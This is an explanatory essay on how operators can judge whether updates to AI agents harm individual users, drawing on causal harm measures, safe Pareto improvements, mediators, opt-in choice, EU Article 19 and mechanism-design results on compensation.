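Suppose an agent samples its outputs at random, and every user has a 75% chance of success with the old version and a 77% chance with the new one. Many users will still fail with the new version on tasks where the old one would have succeeded by chance. Counting these failures double could lead an operator to keep a version that is worse for everybody. The case for giving a loss extra weight is much stronger when a particular user loses something she relied on, such as her rent payment.

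Gelman and Mikhaeil propose replacing each person's outcome with her probability of success before comparing the options. The second gun then harms nobody, and an update harms a user only if it lowers her own chance of success. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this, and that under mild conditions the extra weight on harm disappears. The proposal still has a practical advantage for an operator, who can estimate a user's chance of success by running her tasks repeatedly.

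### Whether group averages are enough

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, defend basing decisions only on the average outcomes that experiments can measure. They point out that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives special weight to individual harm will generally let more people die. They also quote the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who call that approach "dangerously misguided".

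Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer an example by Mueller and Pearl in which looking at individual harm seems necessary. In a trial, a drug lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, and show that the drug would kill 21% of the men. Sarvet and Stensrud find the same harm using averages. The drug raises deaths by 70 percentage points among the 30% of men who would not choose it, and 0.3 × 70 = 21. They prove more generally that, with the same data, one approach can establish harm exactly when the other can.

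Kallus's lower bound is also above zero only if some group loses on average. The 1% in the three-group example is C's ten-point loss multiplied by its 10% share of users. To prove that an update hurt someone, an operator therefore has to find a group that lost on average. As the drug example suggests, the operator can form useful groups by asking users, before assigning them to an arm, which version they would choose.

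A gain in every group doesn't rule out harm to individuals, since the upper bound on that harm can still be high. An operator can reasonably use group tests to decide whether to release an update, as long as it doesn't describe a pass as proof that no individual is worse off. Publishing the upper bound with the results would show how much harm the experiment couldn't exclude.

Counting winners and losers can also lead an operator in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet active. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6):

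| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Still latent (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant infection (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so she switches to them. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3, so she switches again. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients.

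An operator that released every update that helped at least as many users as it harmed could also, after two releases, leave most users worse off than under the version they started with. Comparing average scores avoids such circles if the scoring stays the same, but the ranking then depends on the scores. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of scores that put the outcomes in the same order, yet one ranks strong antibiotics first and the other ranks them last.

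## Updating agents that deal with one another

An A/B test is least reliable when agents act for users with opposed interests, such as when two agents haggle over a price or compete for the same appointment. An update to one agent changes how the other responds, so each user's gain depends on what both agents do.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents book appointments at the same clinic. The old version can only request one slot. An update lets it also place holds on several slots while its user decides. If only one agent does this, its user gets a wide choice and the other user finds little left. If both do it, the holds block most of the calendar and both users get poor appointments. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

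| | Ben's agent requests one slot | Ben's agent holds several |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent requests one slot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ana's agent holds several | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the operator updates only Ana's agent, her payoff rises from 2 to 3, and the same happens for Ben if only his agent is updated. But once both agents can hold several slots, doing so is better for each user whatever the other agent does, so both agents do it and both users get 1. Both users are then worse off, even though the new version can do everything the old one could and each separate test showed a gain. To catch this, the operator has to test the new version against itself. It should also record the other user's payoff in each test, since Ben's fell from 2 to 0 when only Ana's agent was updated.

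Other games are harder to judge because they can settle in several ways. In Chicken, each agent can dare (insist on what it wants) or swerve (give way):

| | Ben's agent dares | Ben's agent swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ana's agent swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Chicken has three equilibria. Ana gets 5 if her agent dares while Ben's swerves, 1 if hers swerves while Ben's dares, and about 2.67 on average if each agent independently dares with probability 1/6. An update that made both agents always swerve would give her 3, so she would lose 2 if the agents had been in the first equilibrium and gain 2 if they had been in the second.

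Asking the users what they expect may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will see a benefit in an even lottery between those two outcomes, which is worth 3 to each. Players also have a reason to claim that they expect to win even when they don't expect to.

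### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement avoids the need to predict an equilibrium. It is a change to a strategic interaction that makes every party at least as well off however the original would have been played, given stated assumptions about how the two correspond. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play on their behalf. If Π(G) is the outcome when the representatives play game G, then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

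uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also act without armies, but a country always does better with an army, so both commissions raise armies.

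The two parliaments can jointly tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is actually worth 1. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and the value of every other outcome is unchanged. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

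The argument rests on two assumptions:

1. Agents never play a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing it doesn't change how they play.
2. Agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if we can match their actions so that each player's payoffs in one are u′ᵢ = mᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where uᵢ is her payoff in the other and mᵢ is positive.

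The second assumption is plausible because this kind of rescaling leaves a player's preferences between gambles unchanged, so both games have the same equilibria. Neither assumption specifies which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Sometimes changing only one agent is enough to leave neither owner worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, where the first has an incentive to steal it and the second guards it closely. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, while adjusting its goals so that the choice between two projects has the same structure as before. The second robot then gives it free access, and both owners do at least as well as before. An operator that controls only one of the agents might be able to make a similar change.

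### Chicken with an option to concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add one action to Chicken by letting Ben's agent concede, which gives Ana 8 and Ben 0 whatever Ana's agent does. Swerving is always better for Ben than conceding, so by the first assumption his agent never concedes, and the two agents play as they would in ordinary Chicken.

The improvement uses a token game. Each agent privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal the notes together. The notes have no effect of their own, but the players have committed beforehand to act on them:

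| Notes (Ana, Ben) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the agents then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both really dare with probability 5/12, and both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Ben's agent concedes and Ana pays Ben 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Ben's agent concedes and Ana pays Ben 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Ben's agent concedes and Ana pays Ben 4 |

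In the first row, the lottery is worth 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 to each player. In the second row, Ana gets 8 − 3 = 5 and Ben gets 0 + 3 = 3.

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, which is halfway between v and 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays 5. The token game therefore has the same structure as Chicken, and in its random equilibrium each agent still dares one time in six. Neither player loses by switching, whatever the agents would have done in the original game.

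The new game has to keep a risk of collision, even though the agents could always split the 8. If two "dare" notes also led to 4 each, each player would do better by writing "dare" whatever the other wrote. The new game would then no longer match the old one, and a player who would have won 5 in the original could end up with 4.

The improvement depends on the option to concede, even though nobody would use it in the original game. In ordinary Chicken, which lacks that option, the payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the collision, where the total is lower. Payments could therefore raise one player's payoff in those outcomes only by lowering the other's, so 1, 3 and 5 must stay the same. The only formula of the form mv + b that leaves three different payoffs unchanged is v itself, so −9 can't improve either. Adding the option to concede raises the highest available total to 8.

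### When an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generalise this reasoning. An outcome "survives" if it remains after dominated actions are removed. With payments, a safe Pareto improvement exists if no surviving outcome reaches the highest total payoff available in the full game, because the players can then share a small bonus in every outcome. If some surviving outcomes do reach that total, their payoffs can't change. An improvement then exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is her highest or lowest across all surviving outcomes, and she gets a different payoff in at least one other surviving outcome.

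Suppose that in ordinary Chicken Ana gets 6 instead of 5 when she wins. Her win is then the only outcome with the highest combined payoff, 7, and 6 is her best payoff. The players can replace each of her payoffs v with 0.8v + 1.2, which turns −9 into −6, 1 into 2 and 3 into 3.6, and leaves 6 unchanged. Ben's payoffs stay the same. This is a safe Pareto improvement, but only Ana can gain from it.

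Players might also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This can help when the available outcomes give one player too much for the game's structure to be preserved. In two-player games, it works if no surviving outcome is Pareto-optimal in the full game. It also works if exactly one surviving pair of payoffs is Pareto-optimal in that sense, the pair gives some player their highest surviving payoff, and that player has at least one other surviving payoff. But if token games without this promise offer no improvement, adding it can help only one player.

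Selling a bet to an outsider works in far more games. In ordinary Chicken, the players can promise a bettor 24 if both notes say "dare". When that happens, they both swerve instead, for a total of 6, and pay the bettor 24, which leaves them with the original total of −18. If each agent writes "dare" one time in six, the bet is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the players sell it at that price and split the money equally, each gains 1/3 in every outcome, and their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most that Chicken allows. Suppose the bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible and will pay something for a chance of winning. Then the scheme fails only if all surviving outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher one. The bettor may lose money, as in any gamble. The scheme also assumes that the bettor can't influence the agents, since the bettor would profit if both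 wrote "dare".

To see how often improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions:

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Changing the agents' goals and limiting their actions | 6.4% |
| A single outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with destruction of payoffs | 10.6% |
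| A token game, with payments | 46.3% |

Payments made a much smaller difference without a token game, raising the first figure to 12.1% and the second to 10.1%. If agents also avoid actions that a random mixture of other actions would beat, the share for token games with payments rises to 51.6%.

The 46.3% includes the 33.0% of all games in which only one player can gain, so an update can make both players strictly better off in only about 13% of games. Independent random payoffs are also a poor model of how real agents deal with one another, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often an operator will find an improvement.

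### Agents that renegotiate

Players may agree that an improvement exists but disagree about which one to adopt. In the random games, this happened in 8.4% of cases for token games with payments and 3.2% without. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's and then chooses an action.

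In one example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting between their users, Ana and Ben. The first slot is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both users get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

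A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates.
2. Work out what the two programs would do by default.
3. If both programs propose the same replacement, and it is at least as good for both players, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, keep the default.

The two assistants might both replace "no meeting" with the third slot, for example.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player does at least as well by adding renegotiation to her program if she is certain that others won't punish her for it. Not punishing her means that when renegotiation fails, their programs respond to hers as they would have responded to its default version. Renegotiation then either changes nothing or gives both players at least as much as before. Unlike the original theory, this result covers players who assign probabilities to what the others will do.

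Each program can instead name a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program, so the two don't have to propose exactly the same replacement. A fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap between the sets. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to name a set large enough to guarantee every player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each player, so stubborn assistants would still arrange a meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may get no more than this minimum.

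### Finding safe changes

An operator comparing many possible changes might add its own assumptions, such as "if the agents choose the early slot in this game, they will choose the cheap room in that one". Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, prove that deriving safe improvements from arbitrary assumptions of this kind is co-NP-complete. A single pattern of play that fits all the assumptions and leaves someone worse off refutes a claimed improvement, and such a pattern is easy to check. Showing that none exists can take far longer, and no known method is fast in every case.

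The problem is much easier under natural assumptions, including the two above. For a given list of games, the operator can find every safe improvement in polynomial time (which grows only moderately with the size of the problem) by repeatedly applying a few simple rules. One rule is transitivity. If daring in the first game corresponds to daring in the second, and that corresponds to insisting in the third, then daring in the first corresponds to insisting in the third. The operator can also use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to quickly find the best token game, or one as close to the best as the operator likes. But finding improvements that change the agents' goals is NP-complete, so it can be slow when the agents have many actions.

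### The Pareto Mediator

The clinic's booking system could instead coordinate the agents itself. In the scheme that McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose, each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it. With s for the submitted actions, s′ for the final ones and D for the set of agents that delegate, the mediator chooses s′ to maximise

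Σ uᵢ(s′) over all i in D, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in D.

The mediator can't change the actions of agents that don't delegate to it. If both booking agents delegate and each would otherwise hold several slots, the mediator has each request one slot instead, and both users get a payoff of 2 rather than 1. If only Ben's agent would hold several, Ben's payoff stays at 3 and the other user's at 0, because every alternative would make Ben worse off.

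In two-player games, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. Any equilibrium without randomisation in which both players delegate also has a total payoff at least as high as that of any equilibrium without randomisation in the original game. One player could still get less than before, because this guarantee covers only the total. With more than two players, refusing to delegate can be the better choice.

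McAleer and colleagues compared this mediator with an older design, which uses the agents that delegate to punish those that don't. They tested both with simulated learning agents:

- In random games, the two designs did about equally well with two players and two actions each, but the punishing mediator did progressively worse as players or actions increased.
- In a game with 300 restaurants, based on Yelp reviews, the Pareto Mediator achieved nearly the same total as a central planner when it knew the diners' tastes. When private tastes outweighed the known ones, it did much better than the planner, because diners could choose for themselves.
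- In Cleanup, where two agents must keep a river clean for apples to grow, the agents learned to delegate every time, and both the average and the lowest reward rose.

The Cleanup result is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because its mediator followed a policy trained to maximise total reward and didn't check that each agent did at least as well as before. In the restaurant game, the check used predicted tastes, so the mediator could still move a diner somewhere she liked less.

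### Playing matching games alike

The random-game experiments can't show whether real agents play matching games the same way, because no agents took part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that agents plausibly would, since the new game has the same equilibria and the same dominated actions. But Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that context beyond the payoffs can affect which equilibrium players choose. A language model might respond to the wording of a token game, or to knowing that it is only writing a note.

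An operator can measure this by running the agents many times on both games. Suppose each agent independently dares one time in six in the original Chicken, which gives each user 2.67 on average. If each agent writes "dare" with probability p in the token game, the average payoff is 4 − 6p², so users gain on average as long as p is below about 47%. However, any change in behaviour breaks the stronger guarantee that no outcome gets worse. If both agents would have swerved in the original game, a user could get −2 instead of 3.

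The assumption about dominated actions also needs testing. If Ben's agent sometimes concedes in the original game, Ana gets 8 when it does. The token game never gives her more than 5, so switching to it could make her worse off.

### Keeping commitments

When both players write "dare", they would both rather swerve than go through with a lottery that may end in a collision. If the agents expect to cancel the lottery, writing "dare" becomes less risky, and the token game no longer matches Chicken. The commitment to the lottery therefore has to hold even when both players want to break it. Ana also has to pay after Ben's agent has conceded. The theory assumes that payments lose no value when transferred and that nobody runs out of money.

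An operator that runs both agents can write such commitments into their code. Agents from different companies need another means of enforcement. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions are met, but they acknowledge that their assumption of perfectly readable code is idealised. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose breach anyone can detect by observing the game. One type is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. For example, both booking agents could promise not to hold several slots, which would return both users to 2.

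An update that lets an agent make binding commitments can also cause the kind of conflict that a safe Pareto improvement is meant to soften, if the agent commits before seeing what others have committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé work, describes two AI systems that can't back down because each locked in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other had done the same.

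### Bargaining when conflict costs less

An agent that expects conflict to be mild may demand more. In Chicken, the token game preserves the structure of the original, so agents playing it have no reason to dare more often. But an agent, or its developer, might choose a more aggressive default strategy because the agreement exists. Other agents may then refuse to take part, and any conflict with them will be as harmful as it would have been without the agreement.

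In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could reassure the other side:

- Participation independence means that an agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part in the agreement.
- Foreknowledge independence means that it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

An agent might always demand 60%, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known its counterpart would refuse. This agent meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. The operator can test for both conditions by telling the agent different things about its counterpart and comparing its demands.

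The agenda also defends the assumption that others won't punish renegotiation. If an agent offers a milder fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it, then a counterpart that bargains harder loses the fallback. But the agenda acknowledges that the published program for choosing from sets of outcomes offers the fallback unconditionally, which makes the agent easier to exploit. It says the program needs reworking.

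### People outside the game

These guarantees cover only the players, and the Pareto Mediator's guarantee covers only players who delegate to it. Suppose two shops use pricing agents that sometimes start a price war. A token game that made these price wars milder could benefit both shops in every outcome while their customers paid more. A mediator that divides a clinic's appointments between two booking agents could leave fewer for patients who phone.

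Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that selling a bet is not a safe Pareto improvement for the outside bettor, who has to estimate the odds. They consider this unproblematic because outsiders with no inherent stake in the outcome and no control over it don't face the players' incentive problems. The shops' customers have a stake in the outcome and, unlike a bettor, can't decline to take part.

The 2025 framework by Oesterheld and Conitzer can take customers' interests into account, because whoever chooses the game can rank outcomes by any preferences, not only the players' own. An operator could count a change as safe only if every outcome is also at least as good for customers as the one it replaces. This would rule out the milder price war wherever it raised prices. But someone has to find out what the customers want, whether by having them vote on the change or appoint a representative,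 and each added party makes a safe improvement harder to find.

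## Letting users choose, and getting approval where they cannot

An operator that can't tell whom an update will harm may be able to leave the decision to its users. It can give some updates, such as a new model for a personal assistant, to one user and withhold them from another. If the operator keeps the old version available at the same price and quality, a user who picks the better version for herself gets

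max(uᵢ(old), uᵢ(new)) ≥ uᵢ(old).

If users can keep the old version, it becomes their outside option, so the update satisfies individual rationality relative to that version by construction. The user from the first section values the old assistant at 8, the new one at 5 and no assistant at 3, so she can stay with the old one and keep her 8. The operator doesn't have to measure her utility or know why she prefers the old version, so the choice also protects things that no benchmark detects, such as some users' attachment to GPT-4o.

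### When the choice fails to protect users

The inequality holds only if the old service stays as good as it was, and other people's choices can make it worse. For example, users who keep the old appointment agent lose slots to those whose new version checks for cancellations every minute. In the booking game from the previous section, both users would opt in to holding several slots, and both their payoffs would fall from 2 to 1. A user who then switched back alone would get 0. Patients who phone the clinic don't use the agent, so they have no version to choose.

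A security flaw can also reduce the value of the old version. Once attackers know of the flaw, a service that was worth 8 might be worth only 4, and a hijacked agent can harm the people it writes to. The operator can preserve users' choice by repairing the flaw in each version it keeps, but this takes more work. If the operator has to withdraw the old version instead, it should treat the update as compulsory and not report that users chose it.

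Keeping an old version running also costs money. If the staff and reserved hardware cost $20,000 a month regardless of how many people use it, that is $2 per user with 10,000 users but $40 with 500. If the operator passes this cost on to the users who stay, the higher price drives more of them away, and the price rises again for the rest.

An operator that rents its model can keep an old version only for as long as the supplier runs it. Some suppliers let developers "pin" a version by requesting a fixed copy by its date, such as the November 2024 copy of GPT-4o. Pinning prevents unannounced changes to the model, but the supplier can still retire it. The operator should check the supplier's retirement dates and notice periods before it promises anything to its users.

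Users can also choose badly, because they see new features on the first day but may take weeks to notice a higher rate of mistakes. If the user in the first example tries the new version for a month and then goes back, she loses 3 for only that month. But going back doesn't undo e-mails the new version has already sent, and she gets her old service back only if the old version can still read her files and settings.

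Finally, many users never choose at all. In the three-group example, suppose each user has one task, only 30% of users ever open the settings, and those who do pick the version that suits them:

| Default | Who ends up on the new version | Expected tasks gained in A and B | Expected tasks lost in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, users may opt in | 30% of A and B | 216 | 0 |
| New version, users may opt out | All of A and B, 70% of C | 720 | 70 |

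Opt-out has the better total, but it lowers the success rate for 700 people who never agreed to the change. Opt-in protects them but loses most of the improvement. If the operator can recognise the groups, it can set each group's default to the version that suits it. Otherwise, it can ask every user to choose before continuing. If the operator enrols everyone and treats staying as consent, it can't tell who approved of the change and who didn't notice it.

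### Article 19 of the EU directive on digital services

EU law regulates such changes in Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which concerns contracts between traders and consumers for digital content and services. The article applies when the contract provides for supply over a period of time. It covers modifications beyond what is necessary to keep the service "in conformity", meaning up to the standard that the contract and the directive require. Fixing a security flaw will often count as necessary. For other modifications, the trader has to meet these conditions:

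- The contract allows the modification and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader informs the consumer in a clear and comprehensible way.
- If the modification would harm the consumer's access to the service or her use of it, and the harm is more than minor, the trader also tells her reasonably in advance what will change and when. This notice must be on a durable medium, such as an e-mail she can keep, and must explain her right to end the contract or her option to keep the unmodified service.

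A consumer who suffers more than minor harm from a change to the service may end the contract free of charge. She has 30 days to do so from the day she receives notice or the day of the change, whichever is later. If she receives notice on 1 March and the trader changes the service on 1 April, she has until 1 May.

She loses this right if the trader lets her keep the unmodified service at no additional cost and that service stays in conformity.

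The right to end the contract protects the consumer much less than keeping the old service does. If the values of 8, 5 and 3 include what she pays and any refund, ending the contract leaves her with only 3, so she will accept the new version at 5. A trader can therefore comply fully with Article 19 and still leave her worse off than before.

Article 19 applies to each consumer individually, because it refers to the effect on "the consumer's" access or use. An operator couldn't answer a member of group C by pointing to the 6.2-point rise in the average. But the article doesn't define "minor", so the operator and the consumer could dispute whether a ten-point drop qualifies. It also gives no rights to people outside the contract, such as patients who phone the clinic.

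### Compensation for changes that apply to everyone

Some updates can't be optional. If one agent divides a clinic's appointments among all its patients, a new way of dividing them applies to everybody. The operator could ask for unanimous consent, but it would rarely get it, even for a very good update. If each of 1,000 users independently gains with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them gain is

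0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

If outcomes for 1,000 users are independent, each user needs about a 99.93% chance of gaining for there to be an even chance that nobody loses. In practice, outcomes are often linked because one fault can hurt many people at once, and this can raise the chance that all 1,000 gain. If each user has a 99% chance of gaining, the expected number of losers is ten whether or not outcomes are linked.

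Compensation can help if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Suppose an update is worth 10 to Ana and 5 to Ben but costs Carla 4, all measured in money:

| | Effect of the update | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Ben | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Carla | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| Total | +11 | 0 | +11 |

Because the effects add up to more than zero, payments can leave all three better off, but it is hard to find out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the operator asks them, releases the update if the reported effects don't add up to a loss, pays Carla what she reports losing, and divides the bill between Ana and Ben in proportion to their reported gains. If Carla claims a loss of 12, the reported total is still positive at 3, so she receives 12 and comes out 8 ahead. Ben has an incentive to understate his gain, because that reduces his share of the bill. If he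 claims a gain of only 1 while Carla claims a loss of 12, the reported total is −1, and the operator drops an update whose true effects add up to 11.

### The Mailath–Postlewaite theorem

A better-designed payment rule can solve this problem in some small groups, but generally not in large ones. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much she would gain or lose from a "yes", and these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows from the start that "yes" is efficient.

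*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) illustrates the trade-off behind the result with a town that wants to pay a factory to pollute less. A resident can report honestly how much she dislikes pollution and pay accordingly, or she can understate it and pay less, at some risk that this leaves the town short of the money it needs. As the town grows, her report affects the outcome less, so that risk shrinks, but she still saves as much by understating, and eventually every resident prefers to understate.

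The limit is strict. For example, suppose an update saves the operator $6 per user. Each user independently has a 50% chance of losing $10 and otherwise loses nothing, and only that user knows whether she will lose money. The average loss is $5, so the update is usually worth making. The operator can compensate users only from the savings, and each user has the right to refuse.

Let q be the overall probability that the operator releases the update, and q₁ the probability when a particular user reports a loss.

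1. A user who would lose $10 takes part only if she expects a payment of at least 10q₁.
2. A user who would lose nothing could make the same report and collect the same payment. To keep her honest, the operator has to pay her at least as much for the truth.
3. The average payment per user is therefore at least 10q₁, while the savings average 6q. The scheme can pay for itself only if q₁ ≤ 0.6q.
4. Half of all reports are of a loss, so q is the average of q₁ and the probability after a report of no loss. The latter must then be at least 1.4q, which means that one user's report has to shift the probability of release by at least 0.8q.
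5. With n independent users, one report can shift that probability by at most 1/√n, averaged over users. So 0.8q ≤ 1/√n, which gives q ≤ 1.25/√n.

| Users | Chance that the savings cover everyone's losses | Highest possible chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 40% |
| 100 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.25% |

This limit applies to every combination of votes, questionnaires and payments that meets the assumptions. The operator could avoid it by adding $4 per user from other funds. It could then pay everyone $10 without asking any questions, and no user would be worse off. This works only if the operator knows the largest possible loss and can afford to pay that amount even to people who lose nothing.

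Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion when people resemble their neighbours but not the group at large. They study procedures that use only the number of people who report each preference, and that give similar results for different large samples. As the group grows, the outcome of any such procedure stops depending on what people report. The group then either stays close to the status quo or overrides some members' rights.

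Their most striking real case is oil. Wells on the same field compete for the same oil, so the owners do better by running the field as one unit. People generally agreed that this was efficient. Yet in 1975, 116 years after Americans first found petroleum, as many as 60% of the oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas still weren't fully unified.

### Changing what a refusal leads to

The theorem assumes that anyone who refuses keeps the status quo in full. Neeman shows that weaker rights can make agreement possible. Residents understate how much they mind pollution if the factory may pollute freely, because they want to pay less, and overstate it if each of them may forbid all pollution, because they want to receive more. Under an intermediate rule, the factory may operate up to a certain level and the residents may block anything above it. A resident then doesn't know whether she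 will pay the factory to produce less or receive money because it produces more, so the two reasons to lie can cancel out.

An operator could use the same idea when it wants to save money by cutting a shared agent's reasoning effort. It might have the right to cut effort by up to 40%, while users could block any larger cut. If the best cut turned out to be 70%, the operator would pay the users. If it was 10%, the users would pay the operator to cut no further. A user who exaggerated her loss might end up paying more.

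Neeman gives the exact condition under which a suitable intermediate level exists. Usually a range of levels is suitable, so the rule doesn't need to change with every small change in people's preferences. If no level is suitable, an arbitrator has to force people to accept the efficient outcome, but little coercion is needed if the rights are well chosen.

This protects users less, though, because each user can expect to do at least as well as she would after a 40% cut but may do worse than under the old version. Grüner's result in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* has the same limitation. If a veto leads to a majority vote with equal cost shares instead of ending the project, there may be an efficient procedure that everyone is willing to join. People accept it because a majority could outvote them anyway.

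### When people's losses are linked

The theorem also assumes independent losses. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that an efficient outcome is possible in large groups when a common unknown factor, such as how harmful a pollutant is, affects everyone's losses.

To adapt the earlier example, suppose that the share of users who would lose $10 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In a group of 100, a user who would lose $10 takes this as a sign that others would too, and puts the chance that all 99 of them would at about 2%. A user who would lose nothing puts it at about 0.02%. The operator promises every user $505 if all 100 report a loss. If anyone doesn't, those who report a loss get nothing. The first user expects to receive 505 × 2/101 = $10, which covers her loss. The second would expect only about 10 cents from lying, so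 the operator needs to pay her only 10 cents, instead of $10, to report honestly.

This satisfies the participation constraint at the interim stage but is a poor way to ensure that nobody ends up worse off. A user who loses $10 has a 98% chance of receiving no compensation. About once in 100 times, the operator has to find $50,500. Pesendorfer's efficiency result allows this because the budget only has to balance on average. If it must balance in every case, he finds that the project still goes ahead with positive probability in large groups.

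Earlier schemes for linked values relied on payments and fines that could be enormous, which Pesendorfer considers unsuitable for ordinary people. In a later paper, Neeman shows that such results depend on the hidden assumption that a person's beliefs about others reveal her own preferences exactly. But two users may have the same beliefs about everyone else and still lose different amounts.

### Excluding people who don't pay

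An operator has more options if it can withhold the benefit from particular people. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) studies goods that many people can use at once but that a supplier can deny to some, such as cable television or a database.

Say an update would connect an agent shared by 1,000 users to a legal database that costs $4,000. Each user independently values the database at either $10 or $2, with equal probability, so it is worth about $6,000 to the group. If everyone gets access, each user has little influence on whether the group buys it, so nobody has a reason to admit to valuing it at more than $2. The operator can raise only about $2,000 through voluntary payments.

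If it can exclude users, it can charge $9 for access and buy the database if enough people sign up. About 500 will sign up, bringing in $4,500. The other 500 keep their old service and are no worse off, but they miss out on access that would have cost nothing extra to provide. The group's net benefit is about $1,000, half of what it would be if everyone had access.

Norman proves that in large groups no other voluntary, self-financing scheme does much better than such a fixed fee. Under the fee, nobody has a reason to lie about their value, the payments cover the cost, and everyone does at least as well as they would by not taking part, even once the outcome is known. He assumes that values are independent and that the cost rises in proportion to the number of people. If the cost stays fixed while the group grows, a tiny charge per person can be enough, and it may be unnecessary to exclude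 those who don't pay.

The solution is close to an opt-in update, and it also fails to protect people who can't opt out of the effects. Norman assumes that everyone values the good at more than zero, so nobody in the model needs protection from it. But an operator can't exclude patients from the effects of a busier booking system the way it can exclude a user from a database.

### Agreeing on a procedure in advance

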